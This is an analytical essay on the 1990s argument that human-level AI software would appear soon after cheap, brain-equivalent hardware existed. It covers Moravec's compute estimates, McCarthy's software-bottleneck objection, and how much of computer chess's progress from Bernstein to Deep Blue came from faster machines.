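# The 1990s argument that AI software appears soon after adequate hardware exists

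## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

In the 1990s several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argued that a shortage of computing power was holding the field back, and that programs with human-level ability would appear soon after researchers had cheap machines that were fast enough. The argument's main advocate was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He says in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he first wrote up an estimate of the computing power needed, and a plan for reaching it, in 1974, as a doctoral student at Stanford. He argued the case at length in an essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), and gave the best-known version in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

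Others reasoned similarly. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined a case for expecting it in the first third of the twenty-first century. People who hold that computing power sets the pace of AI, and that software will follow without a long delay, can be called "hardware optimists". Some still hold this view. In *Reflections on 2025* (2025), the AI researcher Samuel Albanie called Moravec's version the "Compute Theory of Everything" and said he believed it.

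### Machines, programs and Moore's law

Hardware is the physical part of a computer, including the processor, which carries out instructions, and the memory, which holds the instructions and the data they work on. Software, or a program, is the list of instructions. Each instruction is a very small step, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. The same machine can keep accounts or play chess, depending on which program it runs. A faster processor runs a program in less time, but somebody still has to write the program.

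People in the 1990s debate measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. By Moravec's figures, a $100,000 minicomputer delivered one MIPS in the early 1980s, and a $1,000 personal computer did so in 1990. The unit is rough because processors differ in how much they do per instruction, but this matters less when the argument deals in factors of thousands and millions. Later writers usually count operations per second instead. If one instruction counts as one operation, 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second.

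Moore's law is the usual shorthand for how fast hardware improves. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that unit costs fell as engineers put more components on each chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, he extended a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 to forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975, with the number doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

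In that form, Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not speed or what a buyer gets for a given sum. Bostrom therefore proposed restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is the version the hardware optimists need. Moravec used a similar measure, the MIPS that $1,000 would buy, and traced it back to the mechanical calculators of 1900, long before chips existed.

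Any forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If AI needs machines a million times more powerful for the same money, computing power per dollar must double about twenty times. That takes forty years if it doubles every two years, thirty if it doubles every eighteen months, and twenty if it doubles every year, the pace that both Moravec and Bostrom saw in the late 1990s.

### The objection

Hardware optimists were answering the software bottleneck objection, which many AI researchers held. They believed that progress in AI depends on ideas, knowledge or programming skill, so faster machines alone will not produce it. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, still thought so in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough if people had known how to program them. He added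 that most AI researchers thought human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would be achieved. On this view, trends in computer prices do not show when AI will arrive.

The economist Robin Hanson raised another form of the objection, about knowledge, in an exchange with Moravec that the journal printed as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had long avoided subjects such as chess, image analysis and speech because they thought computer speed set the limit there. They chose subjects where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program had. The first group are processor-limited fields, and the second are knowledge-limited fields. In a knowledge-limited field, a faster machine runs a program more quickly but does not supply the knowledge the program lacks.

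### The argument in six steps

Moravec wrote in a popular style and did not number his premises. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Human-level ability requires some minimum of computing power.
2. The price of that power falls at a predictable rate.
3. Once the power is cheap, many researchers have it.
4. A researcher with more power can make more trials.
5. People find programs largely by trial and error, and not by theory alone.
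6. Therefore programs of human ability will appear soon after cheap machines reach the minimum.

Hardware parity, a phrase that appears in Vinge's paper, is the point at which a computer reaches the estimated processing power of a human brain. The software lag is the time between hardware parity and programs that match human ability. The conclusion, step 6, is that this lag is short.

The minimum in premise 1 is the computing power needed to think at about human pace. A slower computer with enough memory could in principle run the same program, only more slowly, and Vinge allowed for the far-fetched case of a human equivalent on weak hardware that was "literally slow". The minimum also depends on how good the methods are. Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell.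 Better methods could lower the figure. Such gains are called algorithmic progress, which means improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less computing power, or more performance for the same computing power.

Premise 2 can hold without premise 3, because a sufficiently powerful computer may exist for years before AI researchers can use it. Moravec thought that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars would go to physical simulations, which had no cheaper substitute, and that nobody would use one to imitate a single human when millions of humans were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Bostrom allowed up to a decade between the first supercomputer of the required power and general AI researchers having equally powerful machines. Any date for hardware parity is therefore ambiguous unless we know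 whose computer it refers to.

Moravec's account of the past relies on the same distinction. He claimed that the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 (the one-MIPS plateau), while computers in general became enormously faster. If he was right, the general progress of computers before 1990 is a poor guide to the computing power AI researchers had.

Premise 4 shifts the argument from running programs to inventing them. Moravec mentions vision programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS to pick out objects in a cluttered bin. At 10,000 MIPS the same run would take under four seconds. A programmer who waits an hour for each result can test perhaps eight changes in a working day, but could test dozens in a morning on the faster machine.

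Premise 5 is that people find programs by trial and error, and more trials help only if this is true. Someone writes a version, runs it, sees it fail and changes it. The rival view is that a theorist first works out what thinking consists of and then writes a program based on that theory. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec credited progress in computer chess partly to a handful of good ideas, but added that people had selected them by trial and error from a larger number of possibilities. He put the point more strongly in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000): "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice."

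There are other ways to argue for a short lag. Bostrom said that superintelligence required software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come from copying the basic principles of the brain, which he guessed neuroscience might discover in about fifteen years. This argument doesn't need premise 5, but it relies on a forecast about neuroscience instead.

Moravec's writings differ on how short the lag between adequate hardware and AI would be. In a simple model that he sent to Hanson in March 1998, full AI arrives in the same year that the ordinary workstation reaches 100 million MIPS, so the lag is zero. In the 1998 paper, he expected home computers to have that much power before 2030, but he did not expect machines to match people in everything, including movement and social life, until about the middle of the century. On that reading, the lag could be around twenty years.

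### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Summaries of Moravec's view tend to merge three claims into one. The claims need separate names because a person can accept one and reject another.

The *tracking claim*, which opens the abstract of Moravec's paper, is that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which AI researchers get access to faster hardware.

The *necessity claim* is that human-level AI will not come before hardware parity. Vinge made this claim when he wrote that it is probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence until hardware is as powerful as a brain. McCarthy rejected it because he thought old computers would be enough.

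The *short-lag claim* (step 6) is that human-level AI will come soon after hardware parity. It is the only one of the three claims that lets anyone turn a forecast about computer prices into a forecast about AI.

Even if AI requires adequate hardware, it doesn't follow that the software will appear soon after the hardware exists. An airliner needs a runway to land, but building a runway doesn't make an airliner appear. Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist who took part in the exchange with Hanson and Moravec, accepted speed as one necessary condition but listed what he thought was still missing, including ways to represent complex knowledge.

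The tracking claim does not show that the software lag is short, because performance and hardware can rise together with a constant delay between them. If every ability arrived twenty years after the first machine powerful enough for it, performance would track hardware very well and the software lag would still be twenty years. As a summary of the past, the tracking claim also covers only tasks for which somebody found a program, not tasks that may need an idea nobody has had. Extending the trend all the way to human ability, with no delay, would build the short-lag claim into the tracking claim, and that assumption would need its own justification.

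Premises 4 and 5 are meant to supply that reason. If people find programs by trying things, and faster machines let them try more, then new hardware speeds up the search for software as well as the software itself. The missing idea is then no longer an obstacle independent of hardware, because cheap machines also help people find it. Without premise 5, this link fails, because a theorist who needs a new concept of meaning, for example, gains little from a faster computer.

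The two premises leave the length of the lag open. Vinge also expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation", but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if the search was that laborious, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. Moravec and Vinge could agree on how people find programs and still disagree about the date, because the date depends on how many trials the search takes and how much each one costs. Hanson asked Moravec for these numbers or, better still, a production function, meaning a formula that gives the rate of successful trials from the number of researchers and the speed of their machines.

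### Running, training and experiment compute

"Enough computing power" can mean enough for any of three tasks. *Running compute* is the computing power needed to operate a finished program. *Training compute* is the amount needed to train the program once, if it learns from examples rather than being written entirely by hand. *Experiment compute* is the amount needed for all the trials, including failed ones, that people run to find the program's design.

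Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speech-to-text program keeps up with a speaker on a 100-MIPS personal computer, so it uses 100 million instructions for each second of speech. Before the program went on sale, the same kind of computer ran for thirty days to adjust it on recorded speech, using about 260 trillion instructions. Before settling on this design, the team also trained and tested 200 others, at thirty days each. Those experiments used about 200 times as much computing as the training run that produced the product, and a customer who buys the program for a modest computer doesn't see any of that earlier computing.

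Moravec himself distinguished running a program from training it. He wrote that speech and text programs of the time had taken months or years to train, but that each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the training and pass the results on to machines with modest processors.

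His figure of 100 million MIPS, however, is an estimate of running compute, the speed at which a machine would have to work to do what a brain does. Training and experiments require a total amount of computing, which people can spread over many months or many machines. If the estimate is right, a computer at hardware parity is by definition fast enough to run the finished program, but it may or may not be enough to find that program.

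This is also why the argument depends on computers being cheap and numerous. Suppose that one trial of a humanlike program takes a year on a computer at parity, and that the search takes a thousand trials. A laboratory with one such computer would need a thousand years, but a thousand laboratories with one each could finish in a year if no trial depended on another's results.

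## 1974 to 1988: Moravec argues for raw computing power and McCarthy answers

Moravec came to the argument because his programs ran too slowly for him to improve them. He recalled in 2004 that in the early 1970s he was working at Stanford on simple stereo vision, which judges an object's distance from how much it shifts between two pictures taken from different places. His computer, a PDP-10 mainframe of the kind many AI laboratories used, ran at about 1 MIPS. It had far too little memory and could not do even this one task in real time. He concluded that the work of a whole nervous system was much further out of reach.

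Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988), as quoted in Open Philanthropy (2016), that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with a plan to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence", which he dated 12 May 1976, Moravec blamed the field's disappointing results on computers that were about a million times too weak. He thought researchers had once worried about this but had stopped, partly because they feared losing funding. He also blamed snobbery. He wrote that many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where people find the laws first and build afterwards, but he saw AI's problems as engineering problems of scale and complexity.

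### The million-fold gap

Moravec's main calculation compares a computer with human vision. Its unit is a simple operator, meaning one small operation applied to every point (pixel) of a picture. Subtracting the local average brightness from each pixel, which sharpens edges, is an example. The steps are:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a million-pixel picture.
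2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operator. If all of it works as hard as that layer, it applies about 1,000 operators to each picture.
3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 million-pixel operators a second.
4. A carefully hand-coded PDP-10 program took at least 10 seconds to apply one operator to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million pixels is about sixteen times as many, so one operator would take 160 seconds.
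5. The gap is therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

A program may not need to apply every operator to every part of every picture. Moravec therefore divided his estimate by ten and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

He checked the figure with a second calculation, which measured computing power by how many different states a device could move into and how quickly. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second. On this measure, he put the brain at about a million times the power of the PDP-10. Moravec (1978) later pointed out in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that the two results agree, since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain.

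The agreement is weak support. Both calculations contain guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the second counts possible changes of state, whether or not they do anything useful. Neurons firing at random would score as high as neurons solving a problem. Step 2 of the first calculation also assumes that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, which nobody had shown. (In the 1980s Moravec redid the estimate, starting from what the retina was known to do.)

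The gap also depends on how people write programs. Moravec estimated that programs in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI, would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s as hand-coded ones. But the Lisp programs were much easier to write, and he concluded that in general, the less efficient a program is allowed to be, the less time it takes to design.

### Why more power would produce programs

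Moravec had several reasons for thinking that programs would follow once computers were big enough, some of them from biology. Octopuses, birds and mammals developed clever behaviour largely independently, so he inferred that intelligence does not depend on an improbable leap. Their separate evolution shows that a long search can find intelligence, but not how long a laboratory's search would take. Evolution's search ran through about a billion years of animal life. Moravec answered that human culture also works by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining them, and does so many orders of magnitude faster.

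He also explained why such a search need not be hopeless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design has thirty parts and two options for each part. Testing every combination would take about a billion trials. If the designer instead works on three groups of ten parts separately, each group takes about a thousand trials, for a total of a little over 3,000. The result will probably be clumsier than the best possible design and use more parts. A clumsier program needs more computing power, so this quicker way of designing is more practical for people with fast machines.

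Moravec's early form of the trial argument follows from this. He believed that researchers were trying to find efficient methods for slow machines, sometimes with no evidence that such methods existed. With more computing power, they could run competing schemes that were still impractical, compare the results, and use them to make improvements.

Moravec compared AI to powered flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, just as brains show that thinking is possible. He argued that a flying machine with too little power for its weight is very hard to design, citing Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Designers can then learn about lift and turbulence from bad aeroplanes, which is easier than working out an ideal one from first principles.

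The analogy is reasonable about the order of work, since people learn a lot from a poor machine that runs, but it is less convincing about what power provides. A stronger engine moves a wing faster, which gives more lift even if the wing is crude. AI would need programs that turn extra computing power into extra intelligence just as dependably. Game-playing programs that search through possible moves come close, but Moravec named no such program for common sense or language. A flying shingle also can't steer or land. The Wright brothers spent years learning to control gliders before they added an engine in 1903, and much of what people mean by intelligence is more like control than lift.

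Moravec also expected the process to speed itself up. Large computers could run optimising compilers, which translate code into efficient machine instructions, and stronger versions of MACSYMA, a program that did algebra and calculus. Researchers would use these tools to improve their systems, including the tools themselves, so machines would take over more and more of the work.

Some of this feedback was real. By 1978, according to Moravec, engineers designed all new integrated circuits with the help of computers. But the gains from compilers are limited. According to the 1976 essay, programs in a moderately efficient high-level language ran ten times slower than the best machine code, and an interpreter slowed them by about another factor of ten. A perfect compiler would therefore give at most a hundredfold speedup, and only once. It also would not help anyone work out which program to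 write. McCarthy accepted the general idea of self-improvement, writing in 2007 that an AI system might raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but that no program was yet good enough to start.

### McCarthy's comments of May 1976

McCarthy answered with a short list of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, in a file dated 29 May 1976. He shared the essay's general optimism but doubted its conclusions. He wrote that current ideas in AI might fail to produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the power of existing machines, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, with good enough programs.

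Both opinions are versions of the software bottleneck objection. But McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase. This is compatible with most of what Moravec wanted, but not with his confidence that programs would follow.

McCarthy disagreed most sharply with Moravec's claim that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", meaning methods that would work given enough computing power. He called this "simply false" and argued against it using Moravec's own numbers. If vision takes 1,000 operators per picture and the PDP-10 needs 160 seconds to apply each one, it can fully process a picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy put the time at 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours, on the newer KL-10. If a brute-force method for seeing existed, somebody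 could run it overnight or over a weekend and show that it worked.

A robot needs speed to avoid a chair, but a demonstration of the method can run over a weekend. Memory was a real limit. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, and a single million-pixel picture at eight bits per pixel would nearly fill it. But Moravec had complained mainly about speed, and McCarthy was right on that point, because the absence of even a slow demonstration was good evidence that nobody knew a method.

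McCarthy's calculation covers running compute but not experiment compute. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he wrote in July 1976 and revised by 1978, Moravec (1976) described trying to make a vehicle with a television camera drive around obstacles. His program took several minutes for each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped, so one comparison took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, so runs would have lasted days or weeks. Some of these ideas needed very little new programming, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, which he thought was almost certain to help.

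The same reasoning applies to McCarthy's weekend demonstration. A machine could be fast enough to demonstrate a vision program but far too slow for anyone to develop it. At 32,000 seconds a picture, testing one version on thirty pictures takes eleven days. Testing a hundred versions one after another takes three years, or about fifteen on the older PDP-10.

This reply makes the trial argument work only if the claim that solutions were already known is dropped. Moravec kept that claim. Moravec (1977) repeated the sentence about known brute-force solutions in *Intelligent Machines*, and it remains in the 1978 revision of the July essay. In his 1978 article, he made the more defensible claim that people disagreed about how long the right programs would take to write, and that many critical experiments were impossible because computers were too small and slow. Neither man had evidence about how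 many trials the search would take.

Moravec and McCarthy were closer on vision than on reasoning. McCarthy had written "perhaps" about vision on existing machines. In 2000, Moravec granted that it could seem plausible that hardware was already sufficient for reasoning, but he called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

### From an Apollo project to the personal computer

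Moravec first wanted someone to pay for the hardware directly. By his 2004 account, his 1974 plan was to connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers and reach a trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain at the time. The project would have been on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. He wanted to develop the programs on the machine as it grew, so even then he treated hardware as a means of finding software.

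| Year of plan | Machine | Price | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A million linked single-chip computers | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | A smaller number of faster processors, linked | $1 million | About 1986 |
| 1978 | One general-purpose computer | $10 million | By about 2000 |
| 1988 | A personal computer | $1,000 | By 2030 |

The 1976 plan depended on a price forecast. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five, as processors spread into cars and washing machines, and then another tenfold. A basic machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk. After the combined thousandfold fall it would cost $1, and a million dollars would buy a million of them. The forecast was badly wrong, since 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990.

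By 1978 Moravec had calculated that buying the necessary computing power immediately would cost $100 billion, for about 10,000 supercomputers at $10 million each. He called this "an offer easily refused". He recalled in 2004 that at the end of the 1970s it was clear there would be no Apollo project for AI. He then hoped for an effort like that of the weapons laboratories, which might produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he thought even that was unlikely, and he turned to calculating when ordinary price falls would make the power affordable.

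By the time of *Mind Children*, Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain to 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a personal computer to reach it by 2030. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he estimated in the book that the most powerful computers needed a thousand times more power and those used in robotics research a million times more, and that robots would reach human equivalence in forty years. The shortfall for robotics was about the same as in 1976, because researchers' machines had become cheaper but hardly faster.

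The 1974 plan never found the sponsor it needed, but that is little evidence of whether it would have worked. The 1988 plan required only that prices keep falling and that people use the machines. Its forecast was therefore easier to check, but the programming was left to people whom nobody had organised or paid to do it.

In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec (1998) gave two reasons why AI had so little computing power. The minor one was that McCarthy and others had thought more power was unnecessary and had taught generations of students the same. The major one, he said, was money, since all the funds spent on AI over decades would not have bought and maintained one serious supercomputer.

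### What McCarthy thought was missing

McCarthy kept to his view for the next thirty years. He liked to put it as a joke, which Moravec remembered as a need for two Newtons and three Einsteins. In a 1978 version, quoted by Guillén Torres in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy called for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects of funding.

McCarthy was more specific in a draft encyclopedia entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (1978). He wrote that all existing programs lacked a general view of the world and of actions and events, and that human-level intelligence outside narrow subjects would remain far off until somebody made a breakthrough on this problem. One symptom was that programs were hard to teach. A person can learn a game by being told the rules, but to change a program, somebody had to understand it thoroughly and alter it in several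 places, which McCarthy compared to education by brain surgery. A faster computer would not have directly made programs easier to teach.

McCarthy did not dispute the hardware forecasts themselves. When Harvard University Press asked him about *Mind Children*, he recommended publication. In his notes for the report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". But he wanted Moravec to be more frank about wishful thinking, and his letter singled out the ideas for building extremely small computers.

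McCarthy would not use such forecasts to predict a date for AI. In a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published in *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), he said that human-level AI required fundamental conceptual advances, which might take five years or 500. He called Kurzweil a cheerleader who made predictions without working on the technical problems, and grouped Moravec with him. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) said that neither another thousandfold increase in computer speed nor bigger neural nets (programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells) would be enough.

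Moravec and McCarthy disagreed partly about what would count as success. In his 2007 answers to basic questions about AI, McCarthy wrote that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people, this shows that its designers do not understand the mechanisms that do the job efficiently. By that standard, even a brute-force program that worked would leave the scientific problem unsolved. Moravec was content with clumsy programs that worked and could be improved later. McCarthy's own method was to represent knowledge in formal logic, and he said in the 2004 slides that success with this method would bring understanding. He added that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without that understanding.

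## 1958 to 1997: Chess and how much of its progress came from faster machines

Chess was the hardware optimists' best example, because it was one of the few parts of AI with access to the largest computers. According to Moravec, a winning chess machine brought its maker millions of dollars' worth of free advertising, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored computer chess at some point after 1960. Control Data and Cray provided their supercomputers only briefly. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec explained that these were new machines, which the companies were testing before shipping them to the weapons laboratories.

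Chess is an example of a field that escaped the one-MIPS plateau. In 1958 a program on one of the biggest computers of the day played very badly, and in 1997 a machine beat the world champion. But people also wrote much better programs over those 39 years, so we can't tell from the result how much of the progress came from hardware.

### How a chess program looks ahead

Almost every strong program of the period used game-tree search, which the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1950. It works like this:

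1. The program lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each move, and so on to a chosen depth. One move by one player is a ply, so a move and its reply make two plies.
2. It scores each position at the end of these lines with a formula called an evaluation function. A pawn might count 100, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for things like the safety of the king.
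3. It works backwards from the scores. Where the opponent is to move, it assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Where the program is to move, it picks the best.
4. It plays the move that comes out with the highest score.

A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, according to Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. With 35 moves each time, each extra ply multiplies the work by 35, so looking two plies ahead means 1,225 final positions, three plies about 43,000, and six plies 1.8 billion.

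A shortcut called alpha-beta reduces this without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a score of 3. It then tries a second move and sees that the opponent's first reply would hold it to 2. Because the opponent chooses the reply, the second move is worth at most 2, and the program drops it without looking at the other replies. If the program tries the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the full number of positions. Regan writes that in practice each ply then multiplies the work by about six.

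### From Bernstein's program to Belle

Alex Bernstein's 1958 program, the first to play a full game of chess, ran on an IBM 704, a vacuum-tube computer. It looked four plies ahead and considered only seven plausible moves in each position, so it had 2,401 final positions to score. Moravec says it "played atrociously".

Picking plausible moves requires some understanding of chess, and programmers disagreed for years about how much of it to build into their programs. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes two camps. One tried to make programs recognise patterns and form plans as people do, and the other relied on searching all the moves to a certain depth. By the 1970s the fastest supercomputers could search seven plies deep, according to *A short history of computer chess*. That was still not enough to beat David Levy, an international master who bet in 1968 that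 no computer would defeat him in a match within ten years. He won his 1978 match against the program Chess 4.7.

In 1977, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories took brute force further by building Belle, a machine that could only play chess. It had a circuit for each square of the board and wires that ran the way the pieces move, so it could find all the legal moves in a position at once. *Belle Chess Hardware* (Condon and Thompson, 1988) gives the machine's advantage as "speed". Belle became world computer champion. In the early 1980s, Belle and Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer, were the first machines to earn ratings above 2200, the usual threshold for a chess master.

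Belle doesn't quite fit Moravec's account of sponsors and their big computers. Its many hundreds of chips cost only about $20,000 in total, while the supercomputers cost millions. Thompson and Condon made it fast by giving up generality, which they could do only because they already knew exactly which operations they wanted to speed up.

### Thompson's experiments on search depth

Chess has a good measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated *x* points above an opponent should expect to win a share of the available score equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−*x*/400)), which is 50% for equal players and about 76% for a player rated 200 points higher. Grandmasters start at 2500, and Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, was the first player to pass 2800.

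Thompson used Belle to measure how many rating points an extra ply was worth. In his first experiment, published in 1982, Belle played copies of itself that were identical except that they searched one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists five matches of 20 games each, covering depths from three to eight plies. The gain averaged 246 points per ply. In the second experiment, which Condon and Thompson published in 1983, six versions searching four to nine plies each played 20 games against every other version, 300 games in all. The gain averaged 217 points per ply. If each extra ply multiplied the work by five or six, that comes to about 90 points for each doubling of speed.

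If doubling a computer's speed reliably added 90 rating points, that would support the hardware optimists' argument. But the second experiment also suggested that the gain shrank at greater search depths, and both experiments used very few games. If one version beats another by 15 points to 5, the result implies a gap of about 190 rating points, but by Heinz's formula the true score could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, a gap of about 40 to 480 points. The matches clearly show that deeper search won, but not whether the eighth ply added less strength than the fourth.

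Heinz settled this with a much larger test, in which the commercial program Fritz 6 played 14,650 games against itself, with one side always searching one ply deeper.

| Depths compared (plies) | Games | Score of the deeper side | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 |
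| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 |

Beyond seven plies, each further ply added less strength than the one before. The deeper side lost about as often, but it won fewer games and drew more. Haworth later recalculated the statistics and found the result firmer than Heinz had thought. It comes from a single program playing itself, and the gaps in strength may differ against other opponents. Still, it suggests that extra computing power helped less as programs improved, because each ply took several times as much work as the last and added fewer points.

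### Deep Thought, Deep Blue and two forecasts

Students at Carnegie Mellon started Deep Thought in the 1980s. One of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu, recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if somebody made a Belle-class machine a thousand times faster. In 1988 Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, becoming the first machine to defeat a grandmaster in regulation play. A year later it lost both its games against Kasparov.

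Regan recounts that around 1990 two groups of experts drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Hans Berliner, also at Carnegie Mellon, had built a rival machine called Hitech. His team ran its own self-play tests and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's team predicted a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies and followed important lines beyond 30.

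IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team, and the machine they built there, Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. It was weaker than Hsu's predicted rating implied but stronger than Berliner had forecast. Berliner's forecast, however, applied only to machines whose knowledge stayed the same, and Deep Blue's builders had added a great deal of knowledge.

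Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credited Deep Blue's success to its chips and parallel design, but also to a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and search extensions that follow forcing lines beyond the normal depth. Between the 1996 and 1997 matches, they increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480. They also redesigned the evaluation function, expanding it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. They spent most of their time on the evaluation because they had decided that the machine already searched well enough. Years later, Campbell said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that the new system was twice as fast, "but we added a lot more knowledge about chess".

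Six games are too few to tell whether Deep Blue won the rematch because of its added chess knowledge. Regan estimated how accurately each side played by comparing its moves with the choices of a later program, Rybka 3. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2915 in the match it lost and at 2850 in the match it won, with error margins of about 200 points each way. A doubling of speed was probably worth less than 100 points, so the effects of the faster hardware and the better evaluation would both be hard to see in these estimates.

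### How Moravec reached 3 million MIPS

Moravec wanted to put Deep Blue on the same scale as other computers. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position. An ordinary computer would therefore have to carry out

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 trillion instructions a second,

or 3.2 million MIPS, which he rounded to 3 million. (He took this thirtieth of his figure for the brain as support for that estimate.)

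The multiplication is right, but the result is less certain than it appears. Campbell's interviewer at AI Business gives Deep Blue's speed as 100 to 200 million positions a second, which would put the result between 1.6 and 3.2 million MIPS. More importantly, Moravec calculated the computing power an ordinary computer would need to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did. A computer running a better program could play as well while examining far fewer. In November 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer with two processors, played the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. According to Fandom's *Deep Blue*, it examined 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed, but looked 17 to 18 plies ahead. Moravec gives Deep Blue's average as 14 plies.

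Most of Deep Blue's power at chess came from specialized chips. Moravec estimated that the machine could do only about 1,000 MIPS of general-purpose work. The chips made it effectively 3,000 times as powerful at chess but did not speed up other work. His forecasts extrapolate progress in ordinary computers, which accounts for only part of the speed that beat Kasparov.

### Dividing the credit

Moravec attributed the progress in chess to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, along with a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and well-adjusted scores. If each extra ply multiplies the number of sequences by six, exploring ten million times as many adds about nine plies. That is most of the increase from Bernstein's four plies to Deep Blue's fourteen, though Bernstein's program skipped most of the moves.

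But one of those good ideas, alpha-beta, was worth about as much as all the speed. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. With 35 legal moves at each turn and no alpha-beta, that is not quite enough to look seven plies ahead. Deep Blue would then have searched about as far ahead as the supercomputers of the 1970s did with alpha-beta.

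Later programmers found more shortcuts. One, late move reduction, searches the less promising moves to a shallower depth. Another lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if the program's position is still good, it assumes the line needs no further study. Unlike alpha-beta, these shortcuts can miss things. But Regan writes that with them, searching one ply deeper can take less than twice as much computation, down from about six times as much. A computer twice as fast is then enough to search an extra ply, where one six times as fast was needed before, so better software also made each improvement in hardware more valuable.

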